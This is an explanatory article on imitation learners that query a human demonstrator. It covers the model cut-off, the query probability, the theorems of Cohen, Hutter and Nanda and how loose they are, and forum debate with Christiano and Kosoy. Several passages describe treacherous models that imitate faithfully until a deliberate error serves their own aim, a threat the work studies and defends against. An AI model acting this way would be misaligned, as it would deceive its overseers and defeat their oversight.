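# Choosing when an uncertain imitator should ask its human demonstrator: thresholds and query probabilities

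## How an imitator that can ask its demonstrator works, and what has to be set

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act by copying a demonstrator. The demonstrator is usually a human, but sometimes another program whose behaviour people trust. Typically, the demonstrator gives examples first and the imitator then works alone. Some imitators can instead ask the demonstrator for help as they work. At each step, such an imitator either picks the action itself or makes a query. When it makes a query, it takes the action the demonstrator chooses for that step and learns from it.

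*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gave an exact algorithm for deciding when to query in an environment that never resets. Earlier formal work had assumed episodes that start afresh. A driving program can learn by crashing only if it gets a new car after each crash. Without resets, a single mistake can also lead the imitator into situations the demonstrator would never have got into, where past examples help least.

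Imitation interests AI safety researchers because a faithful copy of a careful person is about as safe as that person. Most of the danger comes when the copy stops being faithful. A learned model might match the demonstrator for a long time and then do something else to pursue an aim of its own. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that announced the algorithm, proposes to guard against such models by having the imitator ask for help whenever plausible models of the demonstrator assign different probabilities to an action.

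At each step, either the imitator or the demonstrator chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the record includes who chose. The imitator learns about the demonstrator only from the demonstrator's own choices, because when it acts alone, nobody tells it what the demonstrator would have done. There is no separate training phase, so the imitator starts out ignorant. It queries the demonstrator often at first and less as it learns.

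### From weights to a query probability

The imitator works with a collection of demonstrator models. Given everything that has happened so far, each model assigns a probability to every available action. The probabilities allow for a demonstrator who is partly random, since people do not always do the same thing in the same situation.

Each model starts with a prior weight, and the prior weights sum to 1. Cohen and his co-authors suggest that the collection of models could be all programs that run within a certain time limit, with shorter programs getting more weight. After each query, the imitator updates the weights using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the demonstrator's action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The results are the models' posterior weights. The weights don't change on steps without a query. This method assumes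 realizability, which means that the true demonstrator is somewhere in the collection. The prior weight of that true model, w, will be important later.

With the weights in hand, the imitator goes through four operations at every step:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight, heaviest first.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the summed weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The models it keeps form the top set.
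3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. It adds up these lowest probabilities. Whatever is missing from 1 is the query probability, θ.

The query probability is θ = 1 − Σₐ min π(a), where the minimum is over the models π in the top set and the sum is over the actions a. The imitator then makes one random draw, taking each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it and querying with probability θ.

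The model cut-off, α, is a number between 0 and 1. A model enters the top set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own weight and the weights of all heavier models. The heaviest model always passes, since its weight is compared only with itself. If three models have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second has a ratio of one third (0.3 out of 0.9) and the third has a ratio of one tenth (0.1 out of 1.0). A cut-off of 0.2 therefore keeps two models, and a cut-off of 0.05 keeps all three. A smaller α means more caution, because the imitator takes more models into account. The top set never holds more than 1/α models, because the kth heaviest model has at most 1/k of its sum, and that share must be at least α.

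The minimum in operation 3 makes the imitator conservative. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. (How likely the true model is to stay in the top set depends on α, as the theorems about α make precise.) If the models in the top set agree exactly, the lowest probabilities sum to 1 and the query probability is 0.

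The designer chooses α but not θ, which the algorithm recomputes at each step from α, the situation and the current weights. θ can stay near zero for a long stretch in which all the plausible models predict the same thing, then jump when a new situation makes their predictions differ.

### Two models and one choice

Suppose there are two possible actions, A and B, and two models, each with prior weight 1/2. Model 1 gives A a probability of 2/3, and model 2 gives it 1/3. Any α up to 1/2 keeps both models. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 1/3 for each action, so the imitator takes each action on its own with probability 1/3 and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability, θ = 1/3.

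What actually happens then depends on the real demonstrator, who makes the choice whenever the imitator queries. If Model 1 is true, the probabilities come out like this:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Imitator alone | Through a query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | 5/9 |
| B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | 4/9 |

The demonstrator alone would have done A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The combined system does A with probability 5/9, which is 1/9 too low, and B with probability 4/9, which is 1/9 too high. B is too common because the imitator already does it with probability 1/3 without asking, and the demonstrator sometimes does it too when asked. So a rule that never overestimates the probability of any action when the imitator acts alone can still make some actions more common than they would have been under the demonstrator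 alone.

Now suppose the imitator learns, with α at 0.1. If the demonstrator answers the first query with A, the weights move from 1/2 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 1/3. Both models still pass, so θ is still 1/3, because it depends only on which models are in the top set. Each A in excess of the B's doubles the odds on Model 1. When the answers include three more A's than B's, Model 2 has a weight of 1/9, just above the cut-off. At four more, its weight is 1/17 and it drops out of the top set. The imitator then follows Model 1, and θ is zero.

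The query probability also stays at zero. With only one model left, there is no disagreement to trigger a query, and without queries the weights never change again. If an unlucky run of B's had eliminated the true model instead, nothing in this example could have restored it.

Larger collections of models behave less abruptly. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients by ticking or leaving blank four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star. Each model sets each of the twelve client-and-feature probabilities at 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 531,441 models. A client quits when the recommendations so far fit some other pattern of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, many models were still in the top set after 1,000 steps. For one combination of features, those models gave probabilities from 0.11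 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11.

Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator made about 487 queries per run and no client quit. On most steps no client wanted anything, so it is fairer to say that the imitator queried on about 4% of the steps where there was a choice to make. This is encouraging, but the simulation was designed so that the collection included the true demonstrator, and the collection was small enough for a computer to handle exactly.

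### One score against one line

Most systems in robotics use a simpler method, which reduces the imitator's uncertainty to a single score and has it query when that score exceeds an uncertainty threshold. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) uses a classifier that returns an action together with a confidence. If the confidence is high enough, the robot acts. Otherwise it stops, requests a demonstration, carries it out and adds it to its training data. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses the variance among the actions proposed by several neural networks trained for the same task. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) measures how far a situation is from those the expert has already labelled.

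The last of these collects its labels after the episode ends, when the learner has already acted, so the labels help only with later attempts. A query in the sense used above also protects the learner during the current attempt, which is much of the reason to ask in an environment without resets.

A threshold takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it discards some of the information in the disagreement. In the two-model example, the score could be the difference between the two probabilities for A, which is 1/3. If the threshold is below 1/3, the imitator asks at every step until it has learned enough to change the score. If the threshold is above 1/3, it never asks, so no threshold makes it ask a third of the time.

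The designer must also choose what the score measures. Suppose every plausible model assigns equal probability to the demonstrator picking A or B. The algorithm of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda then makes no queries, because an answer would reveal only the outcome of a random choice. A score based on confidence in the most likely action would stay at 1/2 however many demonstrations the imitator saw, and with a strict threshold the imitator would query every time. Firouzkouhi and colleagues criticize scores based on disagreement between policies for a similar reason. Where several actions are equally valid, such scores can stay high in situations the training data already cover well, so the human answers questions that teach the learner little.

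### What a designer has to choose

Someone has to choose the model cut-off or uncertainty threshold. The cut-off is a ratio of weights, and the threshold is in the units of the uncertainty score (distance, variance or probability), so neither is itself a query rate or an error rate. A value that works for one task may mean nothing for another. In one of Chernova and Veloso's examples, an overly strict threshold marks 28% of the points as uncertain even though the classifier gets every point right. In another, two kinds of situation overlap, and a lax threshold lets the robot act where it can't tell them apart. Some later robotics systems, including *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), start from a budget of human interventions instead.

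The trigger for a query can be fixed or random. A threshold is fixed, so the same score always leads to the same decision. A random trigger queries with some probability, which the algorithm above bases on disagreement between models. Menda and colleagues describe an older rule that lets the expert act with probability β regardless of what the learner proposes, so even a highly unsafe proposal goes ahead with probability 1 − β. Random queries that ignore uncertainty offer poor protection at any given moment, but they continue to provide evidence after the imitator's estimated uncertainty becomes low. A designer might therefore set a small minimum query probability.

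The setting can also stay constant or change over time. In the older rule, β shrinks by the same preset factor with each round of training. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda keep α constant, but queries still become rarer as the models in the top set come to agree.

The uncertainty estimate must also be chosen, and its quality limits how well the other choices can work. Chernova and Veloso point out that if the training points form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, far from anything the teacher has shown them. No confidence threshold can detect this, so they add a separate test of distance. The Bayesian algorithm has a related problem. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, call the algorithm intractable and say that any practical use would need an approximation. An ensemble of models might replace the top set, but they are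 reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

Neither always asking nor never asking is a good way to avoid these choices. An imitator that always asks matches its demonstrator perfectly but saves no one any time. If it never asks, it saves all the time but has no protection when its guesses are wrong. In the non-resetting setting it also doesn't learn, because queries are its only source of evidence.

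Depending on α, the imitator can end up never asking or always asking. At α = 1, only the model with the most weight enters the top set, so the query probability θ is zero from the first step and the imitator follows whichever model started with the most weight. As α approaches 0, more models enter the top set. If every action is given zero probability by at least one model in the set, all the lowest probabilities are zero and the imitator asks every time.

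Whether an imitator can be safe without asking constantly depends on the demonstrator. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that has limited access to a mentor and tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning an irreparable mistake. They prove that in general any algorithm either queries constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. They find an exception when the mentor's policy comes from a class that a program could learn in the standard online setting, where mistakes are recoverable. For such mentors they give an algorithm whose query rate and shortfall in performance both go to zero over time.

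## What the model cut-off guarantees and what it costs in queries

A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, and it pays for the caution in queries. Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems about this trade. Four of them contain the same quantity, s, which combines α with the number of available actions, |A|, and the prior weight of the true demonstrator model, w:

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

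| Theorem | Guarantee | Effect of a smaller α |
|---|---|---|
| Limited querying | The expected sum of θ³ over all steps, without end, is at most s. | The bound rises. |
| True model retained | The true model stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. | The probability rises. |
| Convergence | At each step, add up the gaps between the probability of the imitator taking each action on its own and the demonstrator's probability for it, then cube the total. The expected sum of these cubes is at most s/(1 − α/w). | The bound rises. |
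| KL divergence | Over T steps, the divergence between the imitator's histories and the demonstrator's is at most T^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w). | The bound rises. |
| Unlikely events | For a fixed number of steps, as an event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero, so does its probability under the imitator. | The bound rises. |

The guarantees on convergence, KL divergence and unlikely events apply only if the true model stays in the top set throughout. The right-hand column assumes that α is well below w, as it would be in any sensible setting.

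More caution weakens the guarantees of a close match because the proofs derive closeness from rare querying. If the imitator seldom queries, the models in the top set must mostly agree, and the true model is one of them. The bounds are only upper limits. As α approaches 0, the bound on the imitator's KL divergence from its demonstrator goes to infinity, even though an imitator that ends up querying at every step matches the demonstrator perfectly.

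### Keeping the true model in the top set

The true model can leave the top set only if an unlucky run of choices by the demonstrator makes it look wrong. Any model with a posterior weight of at least α passes the cut-off, because the sum of weights it is compared with is never more than 1. So the chance that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most the chance that its weight ever falls below α.

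The proof tracks the inverse of that weight, which is 1 divided by it. In the two-model example, with Model 1 true and both weights at 1/2, the inverse starts at 2. When queried, the demonstrator chooses A with probability 2/3, which raises the weight to 2/3 and lowers the inverse to 3/2. The demonstrator chooses B with probability 1/3, which lowers the weight to 1/3 and raises the inverse to 3. The expected inverse after the query is 2/3 × 3/2 + 1/3 × 3 = 2, the same as before the query.

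This holds in general. When the demonstrator chooses an action, Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's inverse weight by the probability that all the models together gave that action, divided by the probability that the true model gave it. To find the expected factor, we weight each action's ratio by the true model's probability of that action, since the demonstrator follows the true model. That probability cancels, leaving the sum of the models' combined probabilities over the actions, which can't exceed 1. The weights don't change on steps without a query. The inverse weight therefore never rises in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

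A non-negative supermartingale reaches k times its starting value with probability at most 1/k. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain this with a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from holding a share, its chance of ever reaching ten times today's price is at most one in ten. Otherwise, anyone could buy it, sell at that price and expect a profit. The true model's inverse weight starts at 1/w and must reach 1/α before the model risks being cut off. The probability that it grows by this factor of w/α is at most α/w.

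In the two-model example with α at 0.1, the guarantee is that the chance of failure is at most 20%. The true model drops out if B ever leads A by four, and its rival drops out if A leads B by four, after which the imitator stops querying. Since the demonstrator picks A twice as often as B, the true model drops out first with probability 1/17, or about 6%. The 20% bound is loose, but it is closer to the actual value than the bounds on querying are.

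A designer who will accept a failure chance of δ can therefore set α = δw. With w = 0.01 and δ = 1%, α is 0.0001. The underlying result, as Bengio and colleagues state it, is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δ times its prior weight. They call this bound tight.

They use the top set to filter an agent's actions, blocking any action whose risk is too high under at least one model in the set. They tested the filter on an agent choosing among ten options, some of which could blow up and end the episode. The agent began with equal weight on 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards. Over 10,000 episodes with a large α, the highest risk estimate from the top set exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem requires, but most of these overestimates were for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true risk of one half, a large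 α usually led to an underestimate. A good average result at a large α is therefore poor evidence that the filter protects against dangerous actions.

### Why the query bound uses cubes

The proof of the query bound begins with an easier problem, in which a learner predicts a sequence and sees every outcome. Like the imitator, the learner assigns each outcome the lowest probability that any model in its top set gives. At each step, these lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squared shortfalls is at most s, however long the sequence runs.

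The constants in s come from that proof. It first averages the predictions of the n heaviest models, weighting each model by its weight. The expected squared error of this average, summed over all steps and outcomes, is at most 6/w + 3. To isolate the nth model, the proof subtracts the average of the n − 1 heaviest from the average of the n heaviest and divides by the nth model's share of the weight. In the top set that share is at least α, so after squaring, the division contributes a factor of at most α⁻². Summing over the top set, which has at most 1/α models, raises this to α⁻³. Another factor of four turns 6/w + 3 into 24/w + 12, and adding the errors for different actions before squaring contributes the factor |A|.

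The imitator has a harder problem because it sees what the demonstrator would do only when it queries. Its shortfall is θ itself, so an error of size θ² shows up in the data only with probability θ. The theorem about squares can therefore limit only the sum of θ × θ², or θ³.

Because the sum of the cubes of θ is finite, the imitator can't keep θ above 0.1 for ever, since each such step adds at least 0.001 to the sum. But it may keep querying for ever at a falling rate. If θ at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

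If the models are deterministic, each one assigns probability 1 to a single action. Either all the models in the top set agree on that action, or at least one of them gives each action probability zero, so θ is always 0 or 1. Cubing θ then leaves it unchanged, and the theorem implies that the expected total number of queries over all time is at most s.

### From cubes to a number of queries

For models that are not deterministic, it takes one more step to get a number of queries. The expected number of queries over T steps is the expected sum of θ. An average of non-negative numbers is never more than the cube root of the average of their cubes. The average of θ³ over T steps is at most s/T in expectation, so the average θ is at most (s/T)^(1/3). Multiplying by T gives

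expected queries over T steps ≤ T^(2/3) s^(1/3)

Cohen and colleagues also write, while outlining another proof, that the expected sum of θ grows as T². This must be a loose remark, because a sum of T probabilities cannot exceed T, and their full derivation gives T^(2/3).

The share of steps on which the imitator queries the demonstrator thus tends to zero, but slowly. The imitator must run eight times as long to halve the guaranteed upper bound on that share.

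An imitator can never make more than T queries in T steps, so the bound of T^(2/3) s^(1/3) is an improvement only when T is greater than s. For two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is 2 × 10¹² × 2,412, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. At one decision a second, it would take about 150 million years before the theorem ruled out querying at every step, and about 150 billion years before it guaranteed queries on at most 10% of steps.

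Setting α = δw shows what extra safety costs. Since s contains α⁻³, a tenfold smaller δ multiplies s by 1,000. The query bound contains the cube root of s, so it rises tenfold. With two actions and w = 0.01:

| Accepted failure chance δ | α | s | Bound on the share of queries over 10²⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10¹² | 0.36% |
| 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 36% |

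These figures are too loose to serve as forecasts. In the two-model example with α at 0.1, the bound s on the expected sum of θ³ is 120,000, while the actual value is about 1.2, smaller by a factor of 100,000. The imitator there makes between ten and eleven queries on average before one of the models drops out. The theorem still shows that querying must fade in any environment, even one designed to confuse the imitator, and that the true model can at the same time be very likely to survive.

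### How far events can drift from the demonstrator's

While the true model is in the top set, the imitator takes each action on its own with probability at most d, where d is the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. It also queries with probability θ, and the demonstrator then picks the action with probability d. The action's total probability is therefore at most d + θd, which is 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator alone. Action B in the two-model example reaches this limit. The demonstrator would take it with probability 1/3, θ is 1/3, and the combined system takes it with probability 4/9, which is 4/3 of 1/3.

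The convergence theorem uses the same fact. If each of the imitator's probabilities is at or below the demonstrator's, the gaps between them add up to exactly θ. The bound on the sum of θ³ then carries over, with s divided by the chance that the true model stays in the top set.

Small gaps at each step do not guarantee that events unfold in a similar way, so the KL theorem compares whole histories of actions and observations. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is defined here as

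KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log(P(h)/Q(h))

where the sum runs over all histories h of T steps, P is the distribution of histories with the imitator running, and Q is the distribution with the demonstrator acting throughout. It is the average, over what happens with the imitator, of how many times likelier the history was than it would have been with the demonstrator, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero if the two distributions match. It is infinite if the imitator can bring about a history that would be impossible under the demonstrator, so a finite bound excludes such histories. The reverse can happen: the demonstrator might do things that the imitator never would.

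At a single step the divergence is at most log(1 + θ), which is at most θ. In the two-model example it is about 0.027, well under the limit of 0.33 set by θ. Over T steps the total divergence is at most the expected sum of θ, apart from corrections for the small chance that the true model drops out. This bound on KL divergence is in effect the query bound. It grows as T^(2/3), so the average divergence per step goes to zero, but the total may keep rising. In the thread under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, someone asked Cohen how much data would bring the divergence between histories down to a chosen level. He answered that his bound never approaches zero, however much data there is.

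The theorem on unlikely events is the one closest to what a safety researcher would want. Let p be the probability of some bad event over T steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

T²s / [log(T²s/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + T^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³

It is easier to see where this comes from than to read it. Each step can make a history at most 1 + θ times likelier. If the values of θ were certain to add up to no more than 5, no event could become more than e⁵, or about 150, times as likely. But the query bound holds only on average, and a rare bad event might be one in which querying goes on for far longer than usual. If the event has probability x under the imitator, the expected sum of θ³ within it could be as high as s/x. Allowing for that, the proof arrives at

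p ≥ x × exp(−(T²s/x)^(1/3))

and solving for x gives the longer formula. As p goes to zero with T fixed, x must go to zero as well, though only at about the rate of 1 over the cube of log(1/p).

Cohen and colleagues value this result because it assumes no limit on how bad an event can be. Earlier guarantees for imitators bound the expected loss on a scale with a fixed maximum, where a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% counts about as much as a rise from one in a billion to 1%. Cohen and colleagues argue that the second rise should worry us far more, because people keep the probability of devastating events well below 1%.

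That is a good reason to want such a theorem, but the bound is extremely weak. With s = 4.8 × 10¹⁵ and T = 1,000, it drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in 10^(7.3 million). Since 1 + θ is never more than 2, no event becomes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely in 1,000 steps. This gives a tighter bound, which is below 1 for events rarer than about 1 in 10³⁰¹, but it is still useless in practice.

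The formula also leaves out the chance that the true model drops out, which can add as much as δ to the probability of any bad event. With δ at 1%, the theorems cannot guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-billion disaster stays below 1%. To keep the added risk to one in a billion, the designer would have to set δ to one in a billion, which would raise the query bound by a factor of ten million.

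The weakness may lie in the proof. In the same forum thread, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether the imitator could keep the probability of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, for a small ε that the designer chooses. Cohen thought it could but had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the gap came from his method of proof and not from the algorithm.

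### The cost of a small prior weight

When α = δw, the factor α⁻³ in s contributes w⁻³ and the term 24/w contributes another 1/w, so s grows as w⁻⁴, where w is the prior weight. If shorter programs get more weight, each extra bit needed to describe the demonstrator halves w, which multiplies s by 16 and the query bound by about 2.5.

Some dependence on 1/w is unavoidable. Christiano described a case with N equally weighted models and N decisions, in which a single model disagrees with all the others on each decision. The dissenting model is wrong every time except once, when it is the true model and all the others propose the same catastrophic action. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it seems to have to query every time, for a total of about N, or 1/w, queries. Cohen agreed that no algorithm could do better in that case and added that his own bound was worse.

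For 100 deterministic models with equal weights and two actions, w is 0.01 and, with δ at 1%, α is again 0.0001. That α is small enough to keep every surviving model in the top set. The imitator queries only when surviving models disagree, and each answer eliminates at least one of them, so it makes at most 99 queries in its lifetime, compared with the theorem's bound of 4.8 × 10¹⁵.

Cohen and colleagues do not defend the fourth power. They call their route to the bound circuitous, do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved, and say they may have missed stronger results that need no further assumptions. If an imitator predicted with all its models, weighted by their posterior weights, its total error would be proportional to log(1/w). Predicting with only the heaviest model raises this to 1/w, because in a case like Christiano's the heaviest models can each be wrong in turn.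 Using a top set of several models has the same problem, and the rest of the increase comes from dividing by α.

To avoid the worst case, they also suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, then using the resulting posterior weights as the new prior weights. If half the models confidently expect one action and half another, a single action by the demonstrator nearly doubles the weight of the true model. Raising that weight from 0.01 to 0.1, with δ still at 1%, would cut s by a factor of about 9,600 and the query bound by a factor of 21. The method fails if almost all the models agree during this initial period and each goes wrong at a different time later. Models with aims of their own might well behave like this.

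Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a bound in the thread that does not depend on 1/w alone. She assumed deterministic models, two actions, a known minimum for w, and a known maximum, m, for the combined prior weight of all models that might deliberately mislead. Her imitator compares the prior weight of the surviving models behind each action. It acts if one action leads by more than m or if no surviving model supports the other action, and otherwise it queries. While a lot of weight survives, it queries only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. Later, each answer removes at least one model with a weight of at least w. The total is roughly log(1/m) + m/w queries.

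Christiano accepted that this settled the matter for deterministic humans. He still doubted that m/w would be small, and thought there was a significant probability that it would be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Real people are also partly random, and someone warned in a reply in the thread that extending the result to them might not be simple, because probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity.

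### What the guarantees assume

The theorems on KL divergence and unlikely events assume what Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the demonstrator's choices must not depend on which earlier steps were queries. The proof divides the probability of a history under the imitator by its probability under the demonstrator. Under fairness, the environment's probabilities cancel, leaving only the action probabilities, which the factor of 1 + θ limits.

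The environment is unfair if a client replies more coldly on learning that a program wrote the email. Fairness also fails if the demonstrator grows careless after the fiftieth query of the day, which is more likely with a small α because the imitator queries more. A more basic difficulty, raised in the forum thread, is that a person and a program taking the same action are different physical events, and a hostile model might exploit the difference. The other three theorems hold without fairness, but they cover only how often the imitator queries and what it would do at each step. They don't establish whether events turn out as they would have under the demonstrator.

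Realizability, the assumption that the true demonstrator is among the models, matters to all five. If it fails, w is zero, s is infinite and α/w gives no protection. Even if it holds, the designer has to estimate w to set α. If the estimate is ten times too high, the real limit on the chance of failure is ten times larger than intended. If it is ten times too low, the query bound rises tenfold. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a close enough approximation to the demonstrator would also keep bad events unlikely, but they have not proved it.

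## How many queries to expect, and how to pick the cut-off

The proved bound on queries is too loose to use for planning. In the travel-agent simulation by Cohen and colleagues, the theorem permits 6 × 10¹⁹ queries in a run of 32,768 steps, but the imitator made 487 ± 53 per run, on about 1.5% of all steps and 4% of those with a choice to make. I calculated the bound using α = 10⁻¹⁴, 17 actions (sixteen patterns of ticks and blanks, plus doing nothing) and a prior weight w of 1/531,441, which together make s about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰. That value of w comes from giving all the models equal prior weights, which fits the posterior weights printed for step 1,000 of one run.

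A larger α wouldn't make the bound useful. Even at α = 1, where the imitator never queries, s is 2.2 × 10⁸, more than 6,000 times the number of steps. So nobody could have chosen α for this simulation by working backwards from the theorem. A designer has to know what determines the actual number of queries, and the two-model example is small enough to work this out exactly.

### What an easy case costs

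Suppose again that Model 1 is true. The demonstrator picks A two times in three, so the lead of A's over B's grows by one every three queries on average. With α at 10⁻², Model 2 drops out when the lead reaches 7, because its weight is then 1/129. That takes about 21 queries. A cut-off of 10⁻⁶ requires a lead of 20, and 10⁻¹⁴ requires a lead of 47.

The third column below repeats the calculation for two models that are harder to tell apart, one giving A a probability of 51% and the other 49%. All the counts ignore the small chance that the true model drops out first.

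| α | Queries, 2/3 against 1/3 | Queries, 51% against 49% | s, the proved bound on the sum of θ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 21 | 5,750 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 17,300 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 141 | 40,300 | 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ |

Making α ten times smaller adds about ten queries in the second column, but it multiplies the theorem's bound on queries by ten. The actual number of queries grows with log(1/α) because every few answers cut the wrong model's weight by the same factor, however small that weight already is.

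The same reasoning applies to other pairs of models. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations from a fixed distribution, each observation increases the log ratio of the true theory's posterior weight to a rival's by, on average, the KL divergence between them. A rival that starts with the same weight as the true theory therefore stays above the cut-off α for roughly log(1/α) divided by that divergence. For 2/3 against 1/3, the divergence is a third of a bit per query, and α = 10⁻¹⁴ corresponds to 46.5 bits, so the rival stays above the cut-off for about 140 queries.

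The divergence between the two models affects the number of queries far more than α does. Lowering α from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁴ multiplies the number by about seven, while bringing the models close together multiplies it by nearly 300. When the models are two percentage points apart, a difference that hardly matters, θ is 0.02, so the imitator's 40,300 queries are spread over about two million decisions.

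A small difference between models sometimes matters. Suppose the true model gives some disastrous action a probability of zero and its rival gives it one in a thousand. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator needs about 32,000 queries to discard the rival, at a rate of one query per thousand decisions. It won't take the disastrous action in the meantime, because the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives that action is zero.

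These examples also make the theorem's use of cubes seem less odd. In both columns, the sum of θ³ at α = 10⁻¹⁴ is about 16, although one imitator makes 141 queries and the other makes 40,300. For two evenly weighted models that both give A a probability near one half, the sum stays close to half the natural logarithm of 1/α, however similar the models are. The sum of cubes is therefore the right quantity to bound, but the theorem's bound on it is far too large to be useful.

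### Reading the simulation again

The logarithmic rule accounts for most of the queries in the travel-agent simulation. Each client has four features, and where the true probability of a tick is 1/3 or 2/3, the imitator needs about 141 queries to rule out the other value. For three clients, that would be 423 queries. The total should be somewhat higher, because the imitator keeps querying about a client until it has settled the slowest of the four features. In the simulation it made 487 queries, or about 162 per client.

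At the start, θ is 80/81 whenever a client asks for a restaurant, because the models' predictions barely overlap. By step 1,000 of the printed run, the demonstrator had answered 44 queries about the second client and had ticked two of the four features every time. With the weights at that point, θ is about 0.63 for this client.

Each client eventually stops generating queries, so the 4% figure applies only to a run of this length. If the run had been twice as long, the share would have been roughly 2%.

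The α in this simulation was far more cautious than it had to be. Cohen and colleagues advise setting it a few orders of magnitude below w, and 10⁻¹⁴ is eight orders below. That value limits the chance of ever losing the true model to about five in a billion. Accepting a 1% chance would have meant an α of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. By the arithmetic above, that would have reduced the required lead from 47 to 26 and saved perhaps 200 queries, bringing the total to just under 300.

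No client quit in any of the twenty runs, but the chance of a run losing at least one client could still be as high as 14% (the upper bound at 95% confidence). Cohen and colleagues give results for only one value of α, so we can't tell from the simulation how large α would have to be before clients began to leave.

Logarithmic counts like this can be proved under stronger assumptions. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier work by Judah and others, which assumes that the task restarts, the demonstrator is close to deterministic, and the class of models is limited. For an episode of T steps with an error rate below ε, their method needs on the order of T log(T³/ε) labels, while an earlier method needed T³/ε. For T = 100 and ε = 1%, that is about 1,800 labels instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

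### When the wrong models err one at a time

In the easy cases, every query provides evidence against every wrong model. But in the thread under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano describes a case where N equally weighted models mostly err one at a time, so each answer usually eliminates only one model.

The average number of queries is lower than the N Christiano gave, because the query on the fatal decision exposes all the wrong models at once. If that decision is equally likely to come at any point, the imitator makes about N/2 queries before the disagreement ends, compared with N − 1 if there is no such decision. Either way, a million models lead to hundreds of thousands of queries.

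Adjusting α doesn't help here. Any α up to 1/N keeps all N models, so lowering it tenfold from there has no effect. A larger α does reduce queries, but it does so by discarding models without evidence against them. For example, with 1,000 equally weighted models and α = 0.01, the top set holds exactly 100 models. If the ranking breaks ties at random, the true model has a one in ten chance of being in that set at the start.

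Cohen thought the case was preposterous as a description of the real world. He argued that if the first thing the imitator saw were the paragraph he was writing, at least half of the models with more weight than the true one would have predicted something else. As long as this continues, each observation rules out at least half of the remaining models, so 30 observations are enough to rule out a billion. He wasn't convinced that this phase ever ends. If it does, the remaining models could predict correctly but make errors on purpose.

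Christiano accepted that the count would be logarithmic for a while. But he replied that if the designer is mostly relying on that phase, the theorem is not much help and somebody has to analyse the phase itself. He also thought the phase must end if there are any treacherous models, meaning models that imitate faithfully until an error serves some aim of their own. Cohen agreed that a formal analysis was worth having, though he suspected it might just restate his argument in symbols and label it an assumption.

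### The margin rule in numbers

Kosoy's rule deals with the hard case by letting the imitator ignore disagreement when one action leads by more than the margin m, the most prior weight that treacherous models could have between them. She writes ε for m, and δ for the known minimum of w, so her query count is of order log(1/ε) + ε/δ. (Her δ has nothing to do with the accepted chance of failure.)

Suppose m is 10⁻⁶ and w is 10⁻⁹. About 20 queries, each halving the surviving weight, reduce it to around 10⁻⁶. At most about 1,000 models of weight 10⁻⁹ or more can then remain, which allows about 1,000 further queries, or roughly 1,020 in total. In a case like Christiano's, the top-set rule could need hundreds of millions of queries.

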